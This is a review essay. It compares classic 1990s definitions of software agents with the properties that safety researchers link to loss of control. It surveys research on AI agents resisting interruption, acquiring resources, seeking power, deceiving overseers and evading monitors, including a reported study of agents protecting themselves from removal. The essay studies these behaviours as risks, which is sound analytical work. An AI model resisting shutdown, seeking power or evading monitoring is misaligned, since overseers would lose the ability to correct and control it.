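# Do the Classic Definitions of an Agent Capture What Makes AI Agents Dangerous?

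## What the classic definitions require of an agent and which properties worry safety researchers

In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals, without a person directing each step. The field has used the word since the 1970s. In the 1990s, several groups tried to define it, listing properties such as acting without supervision, communicating with other programs, responding to events and taking the initiative. Companies now sell agents that write software and operate a web browser, and safety researchers worry about agents that keep going when something blocks them, take important actions before anyone approves, gather money or computing power, or resist being switched off. Anyone who writes a rule or a safety test for "AI agents" has to decide which systems it covers, so it matters how well the properties in the older definitions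 predict the ones that worry safety researchers.

### The definitions of the 1990s

The list of agent properties that later writers treat as classic comes from *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of what was then a young field. Its "weak notion of agency" covers any computer system, usually software, that has four properties. The survey opens with imagined scenes from the future, and a personal digital assistant that appears in them, running on an academic's computer, can illustrate all four.

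*Autonomy* means that the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. The assistant sorts incoming email by importance without being told where each message goes. *Social ability* means interacting with other agents, and possibly with people, through a communication language. The assistant confers with other people's assistants and returns with a technical report close to its owner's work. *Reactivity* means perceiving an environment and responding in time to changes in it. When an email arrives about a paper the owner has sent to a conference, the assistant interrupts the owner's editing to show the message. *Pro-activeness* means taking the initiative to pursue goals rather than only responding to events. Once the conference has accepted the paper, the assistant, without being asked, starts searching databases for ways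 to get there.

Some AI researchers meant more than this by "agent". On the strong notion, a system has the four properties, and its designers also describe or build it using mental concepts such as belief, desire, intention and obligation. For example, an assistant might store a belief that the conference opens in June, an intention to get its owner there, and a rule for how firmly to keep that intention. Wooldridge and Jennings expected this usage to be more contentious than the weak one, though they defended it against the charge of pointless anthropomorphism. They also mention attributes that other researchers had proposed, including rationality and benevolence. Rationality is roughly the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals and does not act to prevent their achievement. Benevolence is the assumption, striking from a safety researcher's point of view, that agents have no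 conflicting goals and always try to do what someone asks of them.

*Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) reviews ten definitions of an agent then in use and finds that some fail to distinguish agents from other programs. For instance, a well-known textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Every program meets this definition if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting. Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later.

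Their test case was a payroll program. It takes in data about the world and produces results, so in a loose sense it senses and acts, but it fails the definition for two reasons. Its output does not normally affect what it senses later, since this month's payslips do not change next month's timesheets. It also lacks continuity over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until it is called again. The definition thus excludes programs that turn an input into an output and stop, whatever their job. A spell checker that runs only on request is typically not an agent, while one that monitors the user's typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might well be.

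In Franklin and Graesser's definition, an agent's "own agenda" may be one that a designer built in, so the phrase does not imply rebellion. They even accept, as a borderline case, an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells it. The definition is therefore broad enough to include both thermostats and computer viruses.

These writers defined agents to clarify the term and guide engineering, not to identify dangerous software. Wooldridge and Jennings feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term, used too widely to be reliable. Franklin and Graesser hoped to give designers a checklist of essential features and help researchers understand one another. The engineering purpose is clearest in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998), which held that the combination of properties in a single program distinguished agents from related software,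 such as expert systems. MYCIN, the standard example of an expert system, received its information from a user and gave advice to a third party, so it did not interact with an environment directly. The paper also excluded xbiff, a small program that displayed an icon when mail arrived. Xbiff monitored its environment and acted without help, but it had no flexibility in how it met its goal.

Social ability is on the list because agents were meant to work together, which requires communication. Wooldridge (2026) recalled in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the field's founding metaphor was a team of experts who cooperate on a problem too big for any one of them.

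Jennings and colleagues were pleased that the same concept fitted both a personal email filter and an air-traffic control system. That breadth is useful to engineers, who can design both kinds of software in the same way, but it suggests that the concept is poorly suited to ranking systems by the harm they could do. The only danger the paper raises in its opening pages is hype, which some observers feared would lead to a backlash against agents like the one AI had suffered in the 1980s.

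### Language-model agents

Most systems now called agents are language-model agents. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, a developer runs it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it (such as running code, opening a page or sending a message), and adds the results to the model's input. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. The loop provides the two things the payroll program lacked, since each action changes what the model reads next and the run continues over time.

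There is still no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's wording centres on models that direct their own processes and tool use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an agent act, observe the effects and adapt in response. None of the three definitions requires an agent to communicate with other agents.

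Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that these systems meet the 1995 criteria and that "agentic AI" is a new label for the intelligent agents of the 1990s. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), including Wooldridge, agree in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* about reactivity and pro-activeness but not about the other criteria. They argue that developers train language models in isolation to answer users, so apparent cooperation between models usually comes from a script or a coordinating program, and that many multi-model systems also lack autonomy. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) goes further and denies that these systems are agents in the normal sense. Part of this disagreement comes from how strictly one reads the criteria. La Malfa and colleagues expect a social agent to reason about others' goals and negotiate with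 them. The 1995 text requires only interaction through some kind of communication language, which a program that sends and answers messages in English easily satisfies. A typical language-model agent therefore meets the 1995 criteria as literally worded.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) observes that older software agents worked within fixed limits set by a programmer, whereas the actions a language-model agent can generate have no evident limit. Two systems can therefore meet the same four criteria yet differ greatly in what they might do.

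### Four properties that worry safety researchers

Safety researchers usually call this worry loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Four properties recur in the literature on how that could happen, and the classic criteria have to be measured against them.

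*Goal persistence* means continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles, by new means if necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists the capacity to achieve goals "in spite of obstacles" among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from this persistence. An agent shows it when it finds and fixes a bug in its own code, but also when it is locked out of a database and looks for someone's password.

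*Independent consequential action* is action that changes things people care about without a person approving it first. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot often causes harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code the chatbot wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself. When the agent acts directly, there is no user who might reconsider before the harm is done.

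*Resource acquisition* is gaining money, computing power, access or influence beyond what the task granted. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an overview of research priorities in AI safety, lists earning or seizing financial and computing resources among the capabilities that could undermine human control. It reports that some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. These cases fit the definition only if the agents went beyond what their operators had allowed.

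*Resistance to interruption* is behaviour that makes it harder for people to stop, correct or replace a system. The theoretical argument for expecting it goes back to Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Both would be instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve some other goal. The law article *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises the reasoning that continuing to operate is useful for almost any objective.

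That argument leaves a gap, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out formally. Let V be the score a course of action gets by the system's own criterion, given what has happened so far. The system favours continuing when V(continue) > V(stop). This inequality can fail, for example because the task is complete or because the criterion gives weight to authorised interruption. Even when it holds, it shows only that the system prefers to continue. To resist interruption, the system also needs an available action that affects the interruption and a policy that takes that action.

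The definition deliberately leaves out motive. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested whether tool-using agents protect themselves from removal and recorded the reasons they gave when they did. Agents cited their own fate in 37 per cent of those episodes, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. The protective behaviour was at least as common when a cost cut threatened an ordinary tool (64 per cent) as when it threatened the agent (51 per cent). Stated reasons do not prove motives, but the person trying to make the change faces much the same difficulty whatever the agent's motive.

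The table sets each risk-relevant property beside the classic wording that comes closest to it.

| Risk-relevant property | Nearest classic wording | Where they overlap | Where they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal persistence | Pro-activeness; acting "over time" in pursuit of an agenda | Both concern goals and initiative | No classic clause about obstacles, or about when to give up |
| Independent consequential action | Autonomy; acting on an environment | Both concern action without direct human intervention | No threshold for how much the action matters |
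| Resource acquisition | None | At most indirect, if pursuing goals leads a system to seek means | No classic clause about money, computing power, access or influence |
| Resistance to interruption | Autonomy, as control over one's own actions and internal state | A system that controls its actions might also control whether it stops | No classic clause about stopping, correction or replacement |

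Social ability has no obvious counterpart among the properties that worry safety researchers. Reactivity matters only as a precondition, since a system cannot work around an obstacle it does not perceive.

Some of the apparent overlap is only in the wording. Writers in the 1990s called agents "persistent", but they meant that the program kept running, unlike a subroutine, which returns its result and ends. A program that runs for years can still give up on a task at the first error message. Franklin and Graesser mention stopping an agent only once, in an aside. They remark that a human can usually shut an agent down, "but not always", because agents that move around the internet may be impossible to recall. They did not include this point in their definition.

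In the 1995 travel scene, the assistant searches on its own initiative and presents a summary of the cheapest and most convenient options, but the owner still buys the ticket. The four criteria do not require the owner to make the purchase. An assistant that booked the flight and charged the owner's card would also meet them.

More recent criteria are closer to safety researchers' concerns. To qualify for Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents, a system must show autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. Autonomy here includes making consequential decisions without continuous user input. Environmental interaction means substantially changing the environment, which in practice requires permission to write to a computer as well as read from it. Social ability is no longer required, and the criteria still don't include gaining resources or resisting being stopped,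 although the index separately records what emergency stops each product has.

### What it would mean for the criteria to track danger

The claim that the classic criteria track danger could mean that meeting them is necessary for danger, that it is sufficient, or only that the two tend to occur together. Here, a system is dangerous if its own behaviour carries a real prospect of serious harm. D stands for "the system is dangerous" and C for "the system meets the classic criteria".

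If the criteria are necessary for a system to be dangerous, every dangerous system meets them, so P(C | D) = 1. A safety inspector could then ignore everything that is not an agent. A single dangerous system that fails the criteria (a false negative) refutes the claim. Suppose a payroll program has direct access to the company's bank account, and a fault makes it send the balance to the wrong people overnight. The program is dangerous, but it is not an agent under the 1996 definition.

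If the criteria are sufficient, every system that meets them is dangerous (P(D | C) = 1). A false positive, meaning a harmless system that meets the criteria, refutes this, and the assistant that sorts mail and suggests trains is one. False positives waste inspectors' time and burden harmless products, but a false negative leaves a dangerous system unexamined, so a regulator might reasonably accept many false positives to avoid one false negative.

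The weakest claim is correlation, P(D | C) > P(D | not C), meaning that a program that meets the criteria is more likely to be dangerous than one that does not. Even a strong correlation can be a poor guide to whether a particular program is dangerous. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, 100 meet the criteria and 9 of those are dangerous, while 1 of the other 900 is dangerous. An agent is then about 81 times as likely to be dangerous as a non-agent, but 91 of the 100 agents are false positives, and the criteria miss one of the ten dangerous programs.

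Research on loss of control already uses correlations. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 language models on three factors (misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring) and multiplied the three scores together. They ran each model through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when the model completed the harmful objective and escaped the monitor. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was lower, at 0.57, when they compared individual models in individual scenarios. Some of the correlation may come from the study's design, because they built every scenario from the same components that the score measures.

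That score includes autonomy, defined as sustained goal-directed action without human intervention, but it is only one of 13 components, and Huang and colleagues class it as a capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats capability as one of three requirements for loss of control, along with a propensity to use it harmfully and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. The classic criteria deal mostly with capability. The 1995 text describes agents as "able to exhibit" goal-directed behaviour, which does not specify how they tend to use that ability.

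If all 13 models ran in the same loop with the same tools, they would probably all meet the criteria as literally worded. Their failure rates differ, however, and a yes-or-no test that they all pass cannot correlate with those differences. The criteria might still usefully separate agents from payroll programs, but they would have to become matters of degree to separate one language-model agent from another.

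There are four main views of how the criteria relate to danger. The first is that autonomy makes agents dangerous, because each decision that passes from people to a system removes a chance to catch a mistake. The second is that the danger comes from capable, long-range pursuit of goals, from which persistence, resource acquisition and resistance to interruption would follow as instrumental goals. The third is that agency should be defined by what a system's actions do, or can do, to the world, rather than by a list of internal properties. The fourth is that being an agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger, and that assessments should examine the particular system, what it can access and who can stop it.

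## The view that autonomy is what makes agents dangerous

The simplest of the four views is that autonomy, which is already on the 1995 list, is the dangerous property. If a person must approve every action, harm requires both that the system propose something bad and that the person let it through. Without that approval, the system's failure is enough. This is true whether the bad action comes from a misunderstanding, a software fault, a stranger's malicious instructions or a goal nobody intended, so the argument doesn't depend on any theory of AI systems' goals.

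Autonomy alone even covers a case that a fuller definition excludes. The faulty payroll program is not an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, but it runs without anyone checking the payments, and a check might well have caught the fault.

### What people hand over at each level

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the best-known defence of this view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They quote the 1995 definition but treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with five levels based on how much the model controls the steps a program takes. The last column of the table applies their scale to a company's complaints inbox.

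| Level | What the model decides | What people still control | In a complaints inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | Summarises each complaint for a clerk |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works | Sends the complaint to billing or technical support |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What kinds of function the program performs | Picks the refund tool and fills in the amount |
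| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Checks the account, pays a refund, writes to the customer and closes the case |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | Writes and runs a script that changes how refunds work |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users cede control. To reach this conclusion, they collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. They then asked how the benefits and risks for each value change from one level of autonomy to the next.

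They find that autonomy amplifies the risks to privacy, safety and security, and the risks of flexibility, which is an agent's ability to connect to many other systems. Security is the clearest example. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block communication with third parties. But an agent that writes its own code can open a breach that no developer foresaw.

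Other risks exist at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model, which can produce false, inconsistent or biased text. Even a simple processor can seem human enough for users to rely on it too much. Autonomy often makes these risks worse. A reader can correct a factual error in a summary, but a multi-step agent may take several more steps based on that error. Mitchell and colleagues find that autonomy brings both benefits and risks for a few values, including efficiency and helpfulness to the user, and that neither clearly outweighs the other.

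These judgements rest on reasoning rather than measurement. The paper's historical evidence is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The case is good evidence that a human check can be very valuable. It is weaker evidence about autonomy in general, since the check mattered so much because nuclear weapons were involved.

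Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, measure autonomy by how much a system's principal (the person or group it acts for) has to be involved. They adapted their scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it can carry out a single automated task, and at A.2 a range of them, while the principal stays ready to take over at any moment. An A.3 system does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 system needs no help in certain circumstances, with oversight in case those circumstances no longer hold. An A.5 system does everything without oversight or control.

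Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy (A.5) as a goal because it means the principal has lost control. They allow an exception only if the system's effects on the world are wholly contained and its capabilities are significantly limited and reliably aligned with what people want. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also reject full autonomy, but they use the term for a system that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight.

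These papers therefore agree less than they appear to. Suppose a coding agent writes and runs scripts while an engineer watches and makes the important decisions. It belongs to the top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table, although they add that a fully autonomous system runs code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude it. It rates about A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and it does not meet Adewumi and colleagues' description. A ban on fully autonomous agents could cover a large share of today's programming tools or almost nothing, depending on which definition the law adopted.

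*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that regulators should limit how many steps an agent may take on its own. It reasons that a few actions in a row carry little more risk than isolated ones, but that nobody can be certain that thousands or millions of optimised actions will remain safe. An inspector can count actions without observing the state of the world or predicting how the actions will change it, which is probably the best reason to prefer autonomy to effects as a legal test. But the number of actions is a rough proxy for danger, since a single order to sell may ruin a company and ten thousand file searches may be harmless.

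### The software robot that deleted files

Some agent builders of the 1990s worried about this too. In *The First Law of Robotics*, published a year before Wooldridge and Jennings's survey, Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being.

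Their main example is a "softbot", or software robot, whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that it has not backed up. The softbot has neither malfunctioned nor disobeyed. The user wanted to keep the documents, but specified only the disk-use goal and left the means to the softbot.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint. Let C be a condition, W₀ the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of its n actions. In slightly simplified form:

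- dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W₀, it must be true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- restore(C): if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

For the softbot, C might be "this file either exists or has a copy on tape". Under dont-disturb, the agent may never make C false, even for a moment or on a direct order. If deleting valuable files is the only way to free the space, it should refuse. The restore constraint, which is for tidiness, lets an agent decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards, but a direct order takes priority over this cleanup. Neither constraint requires the agent to repair what was already wrong when it started.

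Before the agent adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint. Suppose it considers deleting a file called paper.tex, which has no backup. The deletion would violate the constraint, so the agent must either copy the file to tape or drop the action and find another way to free space. It cannot dismiss the conflict, because the file exists, and it cannot run the command without the harmful effect, because the command always deletes the file.

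The method works only under strong assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni state: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. None of these holds for an agent on the internet. Someone also has to decide beforehand what the agent must not disturb. The idea is still current. In *An ethicist's take*, Trumbull (2026) argues that companies and policymakers should rule out some methods before agents start work, as well as asking whether the agents share human goals.

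Although Weld and Etzioni present this as a problem with autonomous agents, their solution does not reduce autonomy. The constrained softbot still chooses its own actions without anyone's approval, but the constraints limit the states in which it may leave the world. This counts against the view that autonomy is the source of the danger, since an equally autonomous softbot becomes much safer once it can't destroy the files.

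### Factory robots and what a system can reach

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) give the standard counterexample in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. Many factory robots are highly autonomous because they run for long periods without a human operator, but they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues use the example to separate autonomy from agency, which they describe by four other characteristics. They don't use it to show that autonomy is harmless, but it still works as an objection to the view that autonomy is what makes agents dangerous. A robot arm can kill a worker who steps into its path, so factories put fences around such machines, which makes them safer without making them less autonomous.

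Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a software equivalent, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make separately from what the agent can do and where it operates. The same separation appears among existing systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at A.3, the same level of autonomy as a 2024 language model with access to a computer, yet AlphaGo can affect only the outcome of a game.

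In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on whether a computer system was healthy scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Most groups were low in risk, while autonomy varied widely. The ratings are rough, since a model made them from single actions, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests. The risk score also measures how bad the consequences would be if something went wrong, so the data show that high stakes and high autonomy often occur separately, but not that autonomy has no effect on how often things go wrong.

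A defender of the autonomy view can reply that autonomy matters in proportion to what the system can reach. A small model makes the reply precise. Let p be the probability that an action is a harmful mistake, c the probability that a person catches the mistake in time, and H the damage if nobody does. The expected harm per action is then

p × (1 − c) × H.

More autonomy usually means a lower c, while wider access means a higher H. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and one in a thousand is a harmful mistake. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the ten mistakes lets two through, and without a reviewer all ten get through. If each mistake costs $5, removing the reviewer raises the expected loss from $10 to $50. If each costs $50,000, the loss rises from $100,000 to $500,000. The added autonomy multiplies the expected loss by five in both cases, but people would call the agent dangerous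 only in the second. The factory robot is like the $5 case because its fence keeps H low.

The two factors are symmetrical on paper, although this reply may seem to concede the argument by attributing most of the danger to H, the size of the effect. A system does no harm if it can reach nothing important, however autonomous it is, or if it has a perfect reviewer, however much it can reach.

In practice, though, perfect reviewers don't exist. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a malicious user can exploit a system with little autonomy, and a well-meaning user can act on its bad advice. In both cases a person approves the harmful step, so c is close to zero despite the system's low autonomy.

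How closely people supervise an agent also changes with experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. The figures don't show whether experienced users catch as many mistakes by watching as they once did by approving actions. Either way, c depends on the user's habits as well as on the product's design.

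A limit on access is more dependable, provided it holds, because it caps the damage even when the reviewer is careless or malicious. A complaints system at the tool-call level could empty the company's account if its refund tool has no upper limit, while a system at the top level that writes code on a sealed computer could do very little. Mitchell and colleagues come close to this point when they warn, in discussing flexibility, that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. The connection matters at least as much as the autonomy in that example.

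Some researchers have tried to include both factors in their measures. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines an agent's "effective autonomy" to include the actions of any other agents it can influence, so reach is part of the definition. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of agents, rates impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. However, its example of the highest impact is a system that can write directly to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so the impact score already includes some autonomy. A regulator who combined the two scores might count the missing human check twice.

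Autonomy helps determine how likely a mistake is to get through. How much harm the mistake can do depends on what the system can reach, which the 1995 definition of autonomy does not cover. Autonomy is still a useful criterion for comparing systems with the same access. If two agents can both move a company's money, the one that does so without asking is normally more dangerous.

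## The view that danger comes from capable, long-range pursuit of goals

On the second of the four views, danger depends on how competently a system pursues goals and how far ahead it looks, whereas the classic criteria describe a kind of software. If two agents have the same access to a company's money and the same freedom from supervision, but one only pays invoices as they arrive while the other can plan a year ahead, that difference matters most on this view.

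### The three pillars of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, and so the changes it could make in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. If a program is trained only to estimate the probability that a photo shows a cat, it has no such preference. It acquires a slight one if its developers weight cats twice as heavily as dogs.

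The fence around a factory robot limits its affordances, so this view already allows for the main objection to the autonomy view. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three pillars to threaten human control. A system that lacks knowledge cannot find a way past the people in charge, one that lacks affordances cannot carry out a plan, and one that lacks goals has no reason to try. Removing any one pillar should therefore prevent most kinds of loss of control. The claim that all three are necessary rests on argument rather than experiment.

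Their proposal, Scientist AI, would only estimate the probability that a statement is true. It would have no preference about how the world turns out and, as a second precaution, almost no choice about its output. A self-driving car, by contrast, has goals and affordances but is safer because its knowledge is narrow.

The weakness of this approach is that users can put a missing pillar back. A language model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed, but anyone can write a goal into its input and run it in a loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do the same with Scientist AI by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it, and reporting the result. Affordances are also hard to remove completely, because even a model on a sealed computer can influence the operators who read its output. An assessment therefore has to cover the model, software and people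 together.

### Power-seeking and long-term planning

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers which AI systems might try to gain power over people, and concentrates on those with three properties:

- *Advanced capabilities*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
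- *Strategic awareness*: its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining power, for instance from having more computing power or preventing people from turning it off.

A thermostat doesn't qualify because it doesn't plan. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

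Carlsmith focuses on these systems because they could work against attempts to stop them. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He doesn't claim his conditions are sufficient for danger, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

In a later essay, Carlsmith gives a fuller list. The system's plans must actually drive its behaviour, and it must keep to them long enough to complete them. It must care about outcomes over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Seeking power must also be its best option overall. He explains this last condition in words, but a formula makes it easier to follow. The system has reason to seek power if

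p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S,

where p is the chance of success, A is how much the system values the power it would gain, I is its aversion to what it must do on the way, F is its aversion to failing, and S is the value of its best alternative.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with an even chance of success. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, A = 10, I = 2, F = 6 and S = 3. The left side is then 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, which is less than 3, so she does not steal. If her chance of success rose to 90 per cent, the left side would be 6.6 and she would steal. Her motives are the same in both cases, so danger also depends on the options a system has. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but he finds the case for expecting this last condition to hold much less clear.

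Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has proposed six features of goal-directed systems. They are self-awareness (understanding that their own behaviour affects the world), planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by their outcomes), scale (sensitivity to distant and long-term effects), coherence (being unified behind a single plan) and flexibility. Each is a matter of degree. A satellite navigator, for example, is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo adds that the content of the goals matters, since a highly goal-directed system that aims to remain subordinate to people might never seek influence.

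In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose regulation based on the same concern. They argue that "long-term planning agents" have an incentive to deceive people and escape control, and that safety tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. They would therefore forbid developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

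A limit on how many steps an agent takes unsupervised would be easier to enforce than a limit on how far ahead it plans, since an inspector cannot see how far ahead it plans. Carlsmith notes that it may be hard to tell whether a system is planning at all. Controls on resources avoid this difficulty only if a dangerous planner needs resources that harmless systems do not.

The table shows how these four accounts treat the 1995 criteria. It uses Carlsmith's three properties from 2022 and Cohen and colleagues' description of the agents they would ban.

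| Classic criterion | Bengio and colleagues | Carlsmith | Ngo | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Not a pillar | Absent; a system that only answers questions can count as an agentic planner | Absent | Absent |
| Social ability | Not a pillar | Only persuasion, as one possible capability | Absent | Absent |
| Reactivity | Partly, as observing the environment | Partly, as having a model of the world | Flexibility | Absent |
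| Pro-activeness | Goal-directedness | Agentic planning | Planning and consequentialism | Long-term planning |
| *New in this account* | Intelligence, affordances | Advanced capabilities, strategic awareness | Self-awareness, scale, coherence | High capability, long horizon |

Pro-activeness is the only classic criterion that reappears in all four, usually in a more demanding form. The 1995 version required an agent to take the initiative in pursuing goals, but an agent could meet it by looking one step ahead.

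This view leaves autonomy out of its account of danger, which is a real disagreement with the previous view. Human approval offers less protection against a system that can deceive the person who gives it. If deception is the main worry, whether a system needs permission matters less than whether it has the ability and the motive to get around that requirement.

Catalogues of AI risks also reflect this change in emphasis. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion under the heading "Agency", and puts levels of autonomy in an appendix. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists agency itself as a dangerous capability, alongside power-seeking.

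### A mail filter and a long-range planner

Suppose a mail filter sorts messages without supervision, exchanges lists of suspicious senders with other people's filters, responds as each message arrives, and creates a new folder when it detects a new kind of mail. Now suppose a company assigns an agent to expand its business over five years. This agent also works without supervision, negotiates with suppliers' agents, responds to changes in the market, and looks for opportunities nobody has mentioned. Both systems are autonomous, social, reactive and pro-active, so both meet all four of the 1995 criteria.

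The filter and the planner differ greatly on every pillar. The filter's intelligence covers little more than patterns in email. It can move messages between folders, and its goal is met or missed one message at a time. The planner needs to understand markets, contracts, software and people. It can spend money, hire contractors and run code, and its goal concerns the state of a company years from now.

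The textbook section *Agent Design Space* defines an agent's "planning horizon" as how far into the future it looks when deciding what to do. The filter may have no horizon, since it can choose a folder without considering what happens next. The planner could use extra money or computing power acquired this year in each of the next four years, so it has a possible reason to acquire them that the filter lacks.

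The company could also use the pillars to make the planner safer, by limiting it to writing recommendations, restricting it to a single market, or giving it one short task at a time. The planner would probably still meet the 1995 criteria after either of the last two changes, so those criteria would not distinguish the safer version from the original.

### Whether models pursue goals coherently

The main objection to this view is that current models do not pursue stable goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times. A model that fails because it has the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a confused model should fail in different ways. They divided each model's error into two parts:

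error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model's failures are entirely consistent, to 1, when they are entirely inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, normally taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This is partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate. When asked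 an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample, which one would not expect from a fixed drive to keep running.

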